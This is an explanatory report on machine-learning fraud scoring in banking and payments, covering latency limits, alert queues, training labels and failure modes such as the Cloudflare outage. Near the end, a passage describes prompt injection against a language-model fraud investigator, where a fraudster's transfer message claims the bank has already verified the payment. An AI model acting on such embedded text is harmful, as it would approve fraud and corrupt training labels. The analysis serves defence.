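# Security and availability of machine-learning fraud scoring in payments and banking

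## What a fraud-scoring service does in a payment

Payment fraud includes purchases made with stolen card details and transfers that a criminal tricks an account holder into making. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks on fraud models, cites worldwide card fraud losses of $33.41 billion for 2024. Fraudulent payments are mixed in with so many ordinary ones that no bank could pay people to check them all, so banks, card networks and payment firms use software for the first check.

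A fraud-scoring service is software that receives a payment's details and returns a score, which is a numerical estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The score comes from a machine-learning model, a formula that a training program has fitted to past payments labelled "fraud" or "legitimate". The service must answer within a fraction of a second, and other software usually acts on the answer before any person sees it. Anything that stops the service, corrupts it or reveals how it decides can therefore affect customers' money within the same second.

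### From request to outcome

When a customer pays by card in an online shop, the shop's bank (the acquirer) sends an authorization request through a card network to the cardholder's bank (the issuer), which approves or declines it within seconds, according to Visa. A scoring service receives the amount, the merchant, the card, the device and the time at some point on that route, often at more than one.

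*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payments company Ant International, describes the steps that follow in the service the company runs on live card payments. A feature platform first assembles the model's inputs, called features, such as the amount or the number of payments from this account in the last hour. Some features come straight from the request, and the platform has to fetch the others. It fetches the earlier payments of the user, the card and the device, which typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and a numerical summary of the user's links to other users, which Ant computes in advance. The model then takes 46.66 milliseconds on average to produce a score. Finally, a strategy platform combines the score with the rules in force and a cap on the share of payments it may interfere with, and returns the decision.

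Fetching the payment history takes about as long as running the model and matters as much. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that fraud models usually work on features that combine many past payments, because the same purchase can be normal for one customer and odd for another. If the history store is broken, a service whose model works correctly may still return a score computed from the wrong inputs.

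Other institutions hold some of the history that a fraud model uses. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, gives the paying bank's model the payer's own record plus fields from a central directory of recipients, such as account age, payments settled and fraud markers. The directory data may be 12 hours old. In the simulation, the number of payments settled over 12 months is enough on its own to tell a random victim's transfer from a random legitimate one 98.6% of the time. If real data behaved like that, a bank's model would depend heavily on a directory that the bank does not run.

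The threshold is the score above which the bank may hold a payment, refuse it, send it for review or ask the customer for extra authentication, such as a confirmation in the banking app. Payments that score below it pass. In Europe, customers often have to authenticate whatever the score. Visa (2024) requires its members to apply strong customer authentication to online payments on cards from the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, with some exemptions. An alert is a payment or account that the system sends to a human investigator. Alerts can accompany any of the other outcomes, since a bank may refuse a payment at once and still want someone to look at the account. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank whose system either blocks a suspicious card payment or queues it for an analyst, depending on the payment's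 value and on how clear the score is.

Only the lookup, the score and the decision have to finish before the payment can proceed. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a prototype for screening instant transfers, writes the decision log and publishes alerts separately, so a slow disk cannot delay a payment. The European retail bank's time budget also covers generating an explanation of each score, so more work has to finish before the payment can proceed.

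### How long the service has

Firms set their own time limits for fraud scoring. Ant allows 250 milliseconds for the whole workflow, including up to 120 for the model service. The European retail bank allows 200 milliseconds. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025), citing Visa, reports that Visa's network-wide scoring system, Advanced Authorization, answers in under 100 milliseconds. Abolfadl's prototype took a median of 2.71 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor, but it scored simulated payments and kept the model and the payment history in one process, whereas Ant's service first has to collect its inputs from other systems.

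Time limits set outside the firm are longer. Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (June 2025 edition), if an issuer answers too late, the payment times out and the decision passes to stand-in processing, in which the network answers on the issuer's behalf, or to another provider the issuer has named. The exact number of seconds is left to separate technical manuals. For cash withdrawals and for shop payments on Mastercard's Maestro debit cards, an issuer falls below standard if its own outages, malfunctions and timeouts cause more than 2% of transactions to fail for two months running. Mastercard may charge $15,000 for a first occurrence.

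The European Union's Regulation 2024/886 sets the time limit for instant transfers in euros. The payer's bank must check the order, reserve the money and send the payment on immediately, at any hour of any day. The payee's bank must credit the account and confirm within 10 seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account as though the transfer had never happened.

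Ten seconds is enough time for a model to score an instant transfer but not for an investigator to review it, so holding a transfer for review once it is under way comes close to refusing it. According to the regulation's preamble, when banks checked every transfer against sanctions lists, staff could not clear the flagged transfers in time, so the banks rejected them, although the large majority of flags were false. Legislators therefore required banks to check their customers against the lists at least daily instead of checking each instant transfer. Daily customer checks cannot replace fraud scoring in the same way, because the evidence of fraud lies largely in the payment itself.

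### Why decision trees remain common

Many services still use gradient-boosted decision trees, known by the names of software packages such as XGBoost and LightGBM. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to features, such as whether the amount is above 500 euros or whether the device has appeared before, and outputs a number. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. The scorer in PixSim uses 200 rounds of boosting, and each tree has at most 31 end points.

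Tree models suit payment data, which come as tables of amounts, counts and categories. Zeng and colleagues, explaining why trees are a common production choice, note that neural networks do not consistently beat them on such tables. Trees also need little computing power. In Abolfadl's prototype, the tree model took 0.42 milliseconds per payment without a graphics processor.

The best evidence against boosted trees comes from Ant. From June to October 2026, the company split live card payments at random between its new neural model, periodically refitted boosted trees and an older neural model. The 0.5% of payments that the trees scored as riskiest contained 7.39% of the bad payments, compared with 29.79% for the new model. Ant is reporting on its own product, but the random split and live traffic make the result harder to dismiss than a laboratory one. Abolfadl's simulated test gave a more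 mixed result. A neural network that follows the links between accounts scored about thirty times higher than trees on a measure that averages over all possible thresholds. But at the 200 alerts a day that the simulated investigators could handle, both models found 40 of the 44 confirmed cases.

### What rarity does to the figures

Fraud is so rare that the share of payments a model classifies correctly is a nearly useless measure of its performance. For example, a hypothetical bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its scoring service raises 3,000 alerts, and 700 of them are correct.

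| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 2,300 | 996,700 | 999,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

The service classifies 997,400 of 1,000,000 payments correctly, an accuracy of 99.74%. A program that approved every payment would classify 999,000 correctly, an accuracy of 99.9%, but would catch no fraud.

Two other measures, recall and precision, describe the service better. Recall is the share of frauds that the service flags, here 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Precision is the share of alerts that are frauds, here 700 out of 3,000, or 23.3%. The remaining 2,300 alerts each day concern honest customers. The bank's 45 investigators can close 3,600 cases a day, 600 more than the service sends them. A lower threshold would raise recall, but it would also produce more alerts and usually lower precision.

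Precision is low because there are 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so the service raises many false alarms even though it wrongly flags only 0.23% of legitimate payments. Precision changes with the fraud rate even when the model stays the same, so a bank can learn very little from a precision figure without knowing the fraud rate. The public datasets in *FraudBench* include one of real card payments with 0.17% fraud and one of online payments with 3.5%. At 3.5%, a model with the example bank's recall and false-alarm rate would reach a precision of about 92%.

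Reported results vary widely around these invented numbers. The European retail bank's system reached a recall of 83% and a precision of 71% on data held back from training, in a business where about 0.08% of payments are fraudulent. Ant's new model, on live traffic, caught under a third of bad payments within its 0.5% cap. The firms count different payments and different kinds of loss, so the gap is weak evidence of which has the better model.

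### Fraud scoring and money-laundering monitoring

Banks also watch payments for money laundering, often with similar models. Fraud scoring assesses one payment before it completes, to keep a customer or the bank from losing money, whereas monitoring for money laundering looks for patterns across many payments and accounts over time. Examples include a network of "mule" accounts that pass on criminal proceeds, or sums split to stay below a reporting limit. Each payment in the pattern may look ordinary. This monitoring usually leads to a report to the authorities, under legal duties separate from those on fraud.

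Such monitoring traditionally ran in overnight batches. Abolfadl argues that instant payments have removed the time for overnight review and the settlement delay that once let banks recall money. This is true for stopping or recovering funds, but an overnight run can still find a laundering network and support a report. After an hour's outage, the monitoring system can therefore work through the transactions it missed, but a fraud score that arrives an hour late cannot stop a transfer that settled in ten seconds.

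### Failure, poisoning and probing

Financial models increasingly trigger actions, such as blocking a payment, with little chance for a person to intervene, and their outputs can become inputs to later versions. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that small errors can therefore spread and persist. Three threats matter most for a scoring service, and each corresponds to one of the properties security engineers try to protect.

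Failure is a loss of availability, in which the score is missing or late, whether because of a crash, a broken history store or a deliberate flood of requests. Poisoning is a loss of integrity. An attacker corrupts the model by getting misleading examples or labels into its training data, and the service still returns scores promptly, but some are wrong in ways that help the attacker. Probing threatens confidentiality. A fraudster sends payments or requests to learn from the responses how the model decides, while every component works as designed. Fraudsters usually do this for evasion, which means shaping a fraudulent payment so that the model scores it as legitimate.

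Some attacks involve more than one security property. Lunghi and colleagues class evasion as an attack on integrity, so a fraudster who probes the service and then evades it attacks two properties. They also describe an attack on availability that leaves the service running, in which an attacker provokes false positives until the system denies service to honest users. At the example bank, 600 extra alerts a day would use up all the investigators' spare time. The same researchers, one of whom worked at the payment processor Worldline, doubt that poisoning is practical against fraud detection, because outsiders rarely have access to the training data and would have to inject a great many payments to shift a model trained on so many.

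### Who runs the service, and who depends on it

Some banks run their own scoring service, as the European retail bank does. Others rely on a card network or an outside vendor. Stripe, a payment processor, builds its scoring tool Radar into the gateway merchants use to take payments, and merchants can add their own rules on top of the score. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* reports that Visa's Advanced Authorization covers more than 150 billion authorizations a year. In 2025, Mastercard began offering issuers a rules engine that approves or declines payments on their behalf, so a bank that uses it has moved part of its decision onto Mastercard's network.

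Card networks can also decide payments for a bank when its systems fail. Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* describes a backup that covers every issuer on Visa's network and answers in milliseconds within limits that each issuer sets. Mastercard has a further fallback, X-Code processing, for when neither the issuer nor stand-in can decide. According to SoFi Tech Solutions' *Card Network Mandates*, Mastercard extended it in June 2026 to payments in which a substitute number, or token, replaces the card number. These backups let shops keep taking payments during one bank's outage, but under Mastercard's rules the issuer is liable for every payment that stand-in approves. They also concentrate risk. A fault in a network's or vendor's scoring could affect many banks at once, and a fault at a network could disable the backup too.

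Banks also depend on one another for information. In PixSim, about 40% of victims' transfers go to a recipient who already has a fraud marker in the central directory, although no public figure confirms that share. Where banks add these markers when they find fraud, a bank whose detection has stopped adds fewer, which leaves other banks' models with less information.

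## How alerts are queued, investigated and turned into training labels

The example bank raises 3,000 alerts each day, which go into a queue for its 45 investigators. The longer a case waits, the longer a fraudster can keep using the card or account. The investigators' verdicts also become labels for training the bank's next model, so a long queue can make the scoring service worse some weeks later.

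### What investigators do

An investigator opens the alert in a case management tool, which shows the payment's details and its score. The investigator next phones the cardholder, according to *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook. The investigator then marks the payment as genuine or fraudulent and returns the verdict to the detection system. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) adds a written report of the evidence, which managers, lawyers and the police may later rely on.

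For card payments, much of this work happens after the purchase has gone through. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checks payments twice. The first check must finish in about a hundred milliseconds. It favours precision over recall because refusing honest customers does harm, so it misses much of the fraud. A slower second check uses the card's history to raise more accurate alerts. If investigators confirm a fraud, they block the card, which prevents further payments but does not reverse the first.

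The number of alerts a team can review is roughly fixed in the short run. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, worked with the payment processor Worldline on a system that raises 100 alerts a day, a limit that reflects cost and how the work is organised. Phone calls take just as long on busy days. Overtime helps for a while, but a bank that wants to keep reviewing more alerts has to recruit and train people.

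A small increase in the time per case can eliminate a bank's spare capacity. At 80 cases in an eight-hour day, each of the example bank's investigators has six minutes per case. *PixSim*, the simulator of Brazil's instant payments, also uses a median of six minutes, but some of its cases take much longer, so the average is about 7.2 minutes. At that average, the daily capacity of the 45 investigators would fall from 3,600 cases to about 3,000, almost exactly the number of alerts that arrive.

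### How a backlog grows and clears

When more alerts arrive than the team can close, the rest pile up:

backlog = (alerts arriving per day − cases closed per day) × number of days

Suppose that alerts at the example bank double to 6,000 a day for three days. A wave of fraud, a fault that raises scores, or an attacker who provokes false alarms could cause this. The investigators still close 3,600 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 2,400 a day and reaches 7,200 after three days. If they take cases in order of arrival, a new case then waits two days. If the extra alerts are all false, about 840 of the waiting cases are real frauds.

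Alerts then return to 3,000 a day. The team can now clear 600 backlogged cases a day, so the backlog of 7,200 takes 12 days to clear. Halfway through, new cases still wait a full day. Each day of doubled alerts adds four days of recovery, because the daily excess is four times the daily spare capacity. A bank that runs its team closer to the limit saves on wages but recovers more slowly. With spare capacity for 300 cases a day instead of 600, the same incident would leave a backlog of 8,100 cases, which would take 27 days to clear.

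A backlog can also grow without any incident. If ten of the 45 investigators left, the remaining 35 would close 2,800 cases a day. The usual 3,000 daily alerts would then add 200 cases to the queue each day until the bank hired replacements or raised fewer alerts.

Something similar happened at Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, though with alerts about money laundering instead of fraud scores. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* with the company, Block had a backlog of about 18,000 unprocessed alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. If that growth took two years, the backlog grew by roughly 200 alerts a day on average. The regulator attributed the backlog partly to Block failing to predict how Cash App's growing customer base would affect alert volumes and staffing, and partly to new monitoring tools that generated more alerts.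 Block did not add enough staff to review the additional alerts.

Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it to the authorities. Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before an investigation began, and 129 days before Block filed a report. Some reports came more than a year after the alert. The regulator concluded that the delays let potentially illicit activity continue on Block's platforms, and Block agreed to pay a $40 million penalty for this and other failings, including weak identity checks. The case is good evidence of how far a backlog can grow at a large company, but the order gives no figure for losses, so it cannot show how much a similar backlog of fraud alerts would cost.

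### When alerts expire

On an instant-payment system, unreviewed alerts expire before the queue can grow to several days' work. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, which gives investigators more time than Europe's ten-second limit allows. In *PixSim*, a transfer that nobody has reviewed by the end of that period goes through and cannot be reversed.

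The simulator generates about 35.7 million transfers a month among 1.08 million accounts, including frauds in which criminals quickly pass the money on through mule accounts. A scoring model trains on the first ten days, and the researchers measure results over the next twenty. They replay the same simulated world with different rules and team sizes. In the standard set-up, six analysts work mostly during the busiest hours for transfers, and alerts take up about 80% of their time.

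Two of the rules are especially informative. A fixed rule sends payments above one threshold to the analysts and refuses those above a higher threshold without review. A queue-aware rule refuses no payments automatically, but raises the threshold for an alert as the queue lengthens, so analysts see fewer and riskier cases. The table gives averages over ten simulated runs for each team size, with losses shown as shares of the money that victims sent.

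| Analysts | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

With six analysts, the fixed rule loses less money than the queue-aware rule because it stops the most suspicious payments without using any of the analysts' time. But its share of expired alerts rises from 2% to 19% when one analyst is absent, and to 59% when two are. In twenty runs, the researchers established that halving the team removes the fixed rule's advantage. They also tested the queue-aware rule's apparent advantage with four analysts, seen in the table, but could not confirm it on ten new runs under a criterion they had set beforehand.

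The timing of shifts mattered as much as the number of analysts. With the same model and the same total hours, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired when the six analysts' shifts were spread evenly over the day, compared with 2% when staffing followed the arrival of transfers.

When fraud rose to five times its usual level and there were still only six analysts, each rule stopped just 9% to 16% of victims' money before it left, whereas the fixed rule normally stopped more than half. The queue-aware rule can protect investigators from overload only while the scores still separate the riskiest payments from the rest. When the researchers added enough random noise to the model's output, many scores bunched together at the top of the scale. The rule could not raise its threshold above 0.999, so it kept sending alerts however long the queue became, and 99% of them expired. Under the strongest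 noise, the fixed rule refused about 423,000 legitimate transfers in twenty days.

Customer complaints would be a poor warning that a team is understaffed. In the standard set-up, the fixed rule led to 404 wrongly refused transfers over twenty days, 361 of them refused by analysts. When the team was halved, the total fell to 127 because fewer alerts reached an analyst, but fraud losses rose.

All these percentages rest on assumptions about the analysts. The researchers fitted four parameters, such as the share of accounts that act as mules, to the Brazilian central bank's statistics for 2025, but they found no public source for the time per case or the accuracy of reviews. They assumed that analysts refuse 85% of the fraudulent transfers they review when a criminal has taken over an account, but only 55% when a scammer has persuaded the victim to pay, and that they refuse 3% of legitimate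 transfers. The mix of fraud types and the cost of refusing an honest customer are also assumptions, and the simulation applies one rule to every bank at once. The table is therefore not a forecast of any one bank's losses. The steep rise in expired alerts once a team is too small for its workload is a more dependable finding, because it follows from the arithmetic of queues.

### Attackers who know the order of review

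A team that cannot review every alert has to choose which to open first, and most teams use a simple order such as the highest score or the largest potential loss. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, studied what happens when the attacker knows the order. If investigators always leave one type of alert until last, an attacker can choose frauds that trigger only that type. These frauds can succeed even though the model flags them, because nobody opens the alerts in time.

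To fix this, they made the choice of which alerts to review partly random. They treated review as a game in which the attacker sees all the waiting alerts and knows the bank's probabilities for choosing among them, but not which ones it will choose. One program learned by trial and error to attack, and another learned to allocate reviews. Each trained repeatedly against the strategies the other had found so far, until neither could improve much.

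For the fraud test, the researchers used a public set of 284,807 card payments and sorted the frauds into six types. They excluded the alert types that only frauds triggered, since a bank should always review those, which left three types of attack and three of alert. About 96 false alerts arrived each half-hour, and the bank could review perhaps 20 alerts of any kind in that time. The learned policy typically reduced losses by at least 25% compared with the alternatives, which included spreading reviews evenly and two earlier methods from game theory. RIO, one of the earlier methods, did 8% to 13% better than the learned policy against an attacker who simply chose the most profitable frauds, but an attacker who adapted to RIO could worsen its results by nearly 18%. *SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) used a different learning method and reported losses up to 30% lower than with the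 2019 method.

This research is now mainly of historical interest. A real fraudster cannot see the bank's queue, and as Tong and colleagues point out, an attacker who knows less can only do worse. Still, a fraudster may learn from experience, for example, that nobody follows up small payments for several days. A bank can counter this with little effort by reserving some reviews for randomly chosen alerts.

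### How verdicts become labels

When an investigator closes a case, the verdict becomes a label. Most payments never reach an investigator, so their labels come from customers. If nobody reports a payment as fraudulent, the bank eventually treats it as legitimate. At the example bank, 300 frauds a day raise no alert, and the bank learns of them only if customers notice and complain, sometimes weeks later. A fraud that no customer notices is permanently labelled legitimate. A refused payment cannot lead to a fraud complaint because it never went through, so the bank does not find out whether the refusal was right unless someone reviews it.

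Nguyen and colleagues measured how long it took for compromised cards to be blocked on a working card-fraud system. Only 1% were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and only 30% within a day, while a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. They attribute the delay to the limited availability of investigators, who may take from a few minutes to several days to reach an alert, depending on its risk. These blocking times are a close but imperfect guide to when the labels arrive.

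Fraudsters often use the delay to make several payments. More than 90% of the compromised cards had at least one further payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. Some of those payments will have been the cardholder's own. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using these later payments to reassess cases still in the queue. For instance, a first purchase in a foreign country may look suspicious, but if every later purchase comes from the same area, the customer is probably travelling. On a set of more than 30 million payments, a neural network that used the payments before and after the suspicious one outperformed a similar network that used only the earlier ones. The method can help investigators choose which waiting case to open next, though it cannot help to decide on a payment in progress.

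Delayed labels also make training harder, because fraudsters change their methods while the bank is still waiting to learn about the old ones. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, built a model of this process, which they call the alert-feedback interaction. Each day the system sends its riskiest payments to investigators, who return a small number of verdicts quickly. The labels for nearly all other payments arrive days later, after customers have had time to report fraud. The researchers found it better to train two models, one on each kind of label, than to pool everything. As Carcillo and colleagues present the method, the final score is a weighted average:

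score = w × D + (1 − w) × F

D is the score from the model trained on older payments with delayed labels, F is the score from the model trained on investigators' recent verdicts, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose fraudsters have just adopted a new method, and a payment made using it has a D of 0.1 and an F of 0.9. With equal weights, the payment scores 0.5, which may be enough to raise an alert even though the older data contain nothing like it.

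Keeping the labels separate substantially improved the precision of alerts on two sets of real card payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute the gain to a faster reaction when fraud changes, and their tests with artificial changes on particular days supported that explanation. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) developed the approach in a longer paper, also titled *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, with experiments on more than 75 million payments made over three years. However, the method depends on prompt verdicts, and during the example bank's backlog, the model meant to follow recent fraud would receive them up to two days late.

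Another problem is that the model's scores determine which payments it later learns from. Investigators check high-scoring payments, so the quick labels cover the kinds of fraud the model already detects. A new kind that scores low produces no alert and no quick label, so the next version of the model may miss it too. The simplest remedy is to check some payments at random. Shuster and colleagues report that alert systems routinely do this, but it uses up reviews. In Carcillo and colleagues' data, about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, so a team that used all its 100 daily reviews on random payments would find one fraud every five days on average. Their approach therefore reserves only some of the daily reviews for exploration. They also consider labelling some unreviewed payments "legitimate". At that fraud rate, the label would be wrong for only about one in 500 randomly chosen payments.

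Investigators' verdicts can be wrong too. *PixSim* assumes that investigators miss 45 of every 100 scams they review. At that rate, those 45 would enter the training data as legitimate unless the victims later complained. An attacker who could deliberately corrupt labels would exploit the same path into the training data.

### Language models as investigators

Software that investigates alerts could let a bank review more of them without hiring more staff. Shuster and colleagues built such a system from several copies of GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI. One copy plans the investigation, another writes and runs programs that search the payment database and draw charts, and a third interprets the charts. The system repeats these steps until it finds no further line of enquiry likely to change its assessment, usually after about seven rounds, and then writes a report. A separate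 copy reads the report and decides whether the payment was fraudulent.

The researchers tested the system on 250 fraudulent and 250 legitimate payments from each of two synthetic datasets. It caught 98% to 99% of the frauds, and 98% to 99% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. These figures overstate how well it would do on a bank's queue, because half of the sample was fraud and the researchers drew the legitimate payments at random. The false alarms in a bank's queue are legitimate payments that already look suspicious.

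A second test came closer to an investigator's work. The researchers ran an ordinary fraud model on about half a million synthetic payments, then gave the language-model system the 1,500 cases nearest to the fraud model's threshold. Its verdicts raised recall from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on the other, and removed some false alarms. This is a useful gain from reviewing 0.3% of payments, though simulated fraud may be more regular than real fraud.

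The system has clear limits as a replacement for human investigators. It works from the payment database and cannot ask the cardholder, as an investigator can. It also does not learn from its own cases. The researchers had no fraud expert to judge its evidence, so they used two other language models. When it uses charts, the system reads an average of 205,000 to 250,000 tokens (fragments of words) per case, so reviewing all of the example bank's 3,000 daily alerts would take more than 600 million tokens a day. A bank could use fewer tokens by running the system only on borderline cases, where it has shown some benefit, and could leave calls to cardholders to its investigators.

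Language models also give fraudsters a new way to attack, known as prompt injection. A payment record can contain text written by an outsider, such as a merchant's name or the message attached to a transfer. A language model processes this text along with its instructions and may act on it, whereas a decision tree that uses only amounts, counts and categories is unaffected by it. A fraudster might, for example, write in the transfer message that the bank has already verified the payment.

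Shuster and colleagues did not test such an attack and do not estimate how often it would succeed. They removed the word "fraud" from all merchant names in one dataset to keep it from biasing the model, which suggests that they expected text in a record to influence the verdict. They also ran the system's programs on an isolated machine, which limits the damage malicious code can do but does not prevent a misleading message from changing the verdict. If the bank accepted the changed verdict without a human check, the fraudulent payment would go through and enter the training data labeled "legitimate".

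## What happens when scores are missing, late or wrong

A scoring service can fail in several ways while its computers keep running. It may return no score, or return one too late to be useful. It may return the same score for every payment, or compute scores from features that are out of date or missing. Some payments may also never reach the model, while the service works normally for the rest. These failures differ in how they affect payments, alerts and the labels that train later models.

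### No answer, or an answer too late

When the scoring service doesn't respond, the bank's payment software has to act without a score. Letting payments through is called failing open, and stopping them is called failing closed. In an average hour, the example bank handles about 41,700 payments, of which 42 are fraudulent, and raises 125 alerts. If the bank fails open for an hour, it lets through about 29 frauds that the service would have flagged, plus any added by criminals who notice the outage. If it fails closed, it stops all 42 frauds but also refuses more than 41,600 legitimate payments.

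Whether the system fails open or closed, investigators get no alerts from that hour unless the bank scores the payments afterwards. Without those alerts, customers' complaints are the only source of labels if the system failed open, and there is no source if it failed closed. If the bank treated every refused payment as fraud when training its next model, it would add more than 41,600 wrong labels, about forty times the number of real frauds in a day.

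A late score does the same immediate harm as a missing one. Once the time limit passes, the payment software allows or blocks the payment as it would in an outage. The score can still trigger an alert when it arrives, and an investigator may then block a stolen card before the next purchase. With an instant transfer, the money has already gone by then.

Late scores can also make the bank's records misleading. An analyst who calculates recall from the scores alone will count a fraud as caught if it scored high, even if the payment went through before the score arrived. Delays tend to cluster in busy periods, so average response times can hide them. If 2% of scores at the example bank were late, 20,000 payments a day would go without a usable score. About 20 of them would be frauds, 14 of which the service would normally have flagged.

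### The same score for every payment

A service that returns a constant score can look healthy because it answers every request promptly and reports no error. The effect depends on whether a high score means high risk, as it usually does, or low risk.

| Score returned for every payment | If high scores mean risk | If low scores mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on the scale | All payments pass, with no alerts | The service flags every payment |
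| Highest on the scale | The service flags every payment | All payments pass, with no alerts |

A constant score in the middle of the scale flags either every transaction or none, depending on which side of the threshold it falls.

If the example bank's scores were stuck at the safe end of the scale for a day, the 700 frauds that the service normally flags each day would go through. Investigators would receive no new cases, but a team with a backlog might not notice until it had cleared the queue. The bank would also get no prompt verdicts on that day's transactions to use for training.

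If every payment received the same high-risk score, one hour would produce about 41,700 alerts, more than 11 days' work for the investigators even if no others arrived. The identical scores would not help them choose which alerts to review first, so their 3,600 daily reviews would find about four frauds instead of the usual 700. The resulting labels would represent ordinary payments fairly well but include hardly any fraud. If the bank also used the score to refuse payments automatically, its customers' cards would stop working and the bank would hear about it quickly.

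### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, experienced both a missing score and a constant score on the same day. Its model estimates whether each web request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot), so the outage can't be used to measure the fraud losses a bank would suffer. It is still a useful example because the model works much like a bank's scoring service. It scores requests as they arrive, and customers set rules that block requests according to the score. Cloudflare (2025) also published a detailed account on the day of the outage.

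At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that its users could see details of more tables. The program that built the file listing the model's features queried a table's columns without specifying which database to look in. After the change, the query also returned columns from a second, underlying database, which filled the file with duplicate rows. Cloudflare's software reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit.

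Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because bots change their methods quickly. By 11:28, errors were appearing on customers' traffic. Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the software that requests pass through on their way to a website. The newer version did not handle the error caused by loading the oversized file, so it crashed and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero.

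On Cloudflare's scale, low scores indicate bots, so when requests were wrongly scored zero, customers with rules to block bots turned away many genuine visitors. Customers who did not use the scores noticed nothing. If low scores had indicated people, the same error would have let every bot through, and genuine visitors would have had no problem to report.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but staff took about two hours to trace it to the file. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so every five minutes the query produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database it ran on. The network kept recovering and failing, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, coincidentally went down at the same time. Staff at first suspected a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target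 with requests, because they knew of a recent series of very large ones.

At 13:05, Cloudflare staff switched two internal services to the older proxy. It had the same fault, but it produced wrong scores instead of crashing, which did less harm. Staff stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and by 14:30 had installed an earlier, correct file across the network, which restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare later said it had completed engineering work that would have prevented the outage.

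The outage also slowed successful responses, because debugging tools used so much computing power adding information to each error report. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard until about 15:30. A bank could face a similar surge when scoring resumes, as customers retry refused payments. If its model counts recent attempts on a card, those retries could also make honest customers look riskier.

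### Stale or missing features

Faulty inputs are harder to spot than a constant score because the scores still vary and most of them look plausible. Suppose the feature that counts a card's payments in the last hour sticks at zero. A thief's twentieth purchase with a stolen card then looks like the card's first that hour. If account age sticks at zero instead, long-standing customers look new and false alarms increase.

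Some features are out of date even when everything works as intended. In *PixSim*, the recipient directory lags by up to 12 hours, so a recipient given a fraud marker in the morning may still look clean in the evening. A fault that stops the directory from updating would lengthen this delay without producing any missing values.

The effect on the number of alerts may be small enough to look like normal variation. Suppose a broken feature reduces the example bank's recall from 70% to 50% and leaves false alarms unchanged. The service would raise 2,800 alerts a day instead of 3,000, a drop of 7%, but it would miss 200 more frauds each day. Precision would fall from 23.3% to about 18%, which investigators might notice as a run of cases that turn out not to be fraud.

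Cloudflare's email-security service had a mild failure of this kind during the November outage. It lost access to a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses, which made its spam detection less accurate and stopped some checks on the age of new domains. Email delivery continued, and Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers, presumably because the service had enough other evidence. A fraud model that relies heavily on one source would be less protected against losing it.

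Broken features can also damage training data even when every label is correct. If the bank stores features as the service used them, its next model will learn from thefts that appear to involve no recent payments. That model may then give too little weight to the payment count, even after engineers repair the count. The bank can avoid this by recalculating features from the payment history before training. But tests on the recalculated features will overstate how well the model performed for customers during the fault.

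### Payments that never reach the model

A fault in a data feed can keep some payments from reaching the scoring service while the service scores all the others correctly. The missing payments raise no alerts. If the bank builds its training data from the service's records, those payments will be missing from the training data too, even if customers later report them as fraud.

Metro Bank, a British bank, had such a gap for years in its monitoring for money laundering. This is a different task from fraud scoring, but it can leave payments unchecked in the same way. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, fined the bank £16.7 million in 2024, and its *Final Notice* (2024) describes the fault in detail.

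Metro Bank introduced an automated monitoring system on 6 June 2016. The system accepted a transaction only if it already held a record of the account. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the program that exported the bank's data looked for the wrong date and left out the account record. The monitoring system then rejected that account's transactions, including those on later days, until the bank updated the account record.

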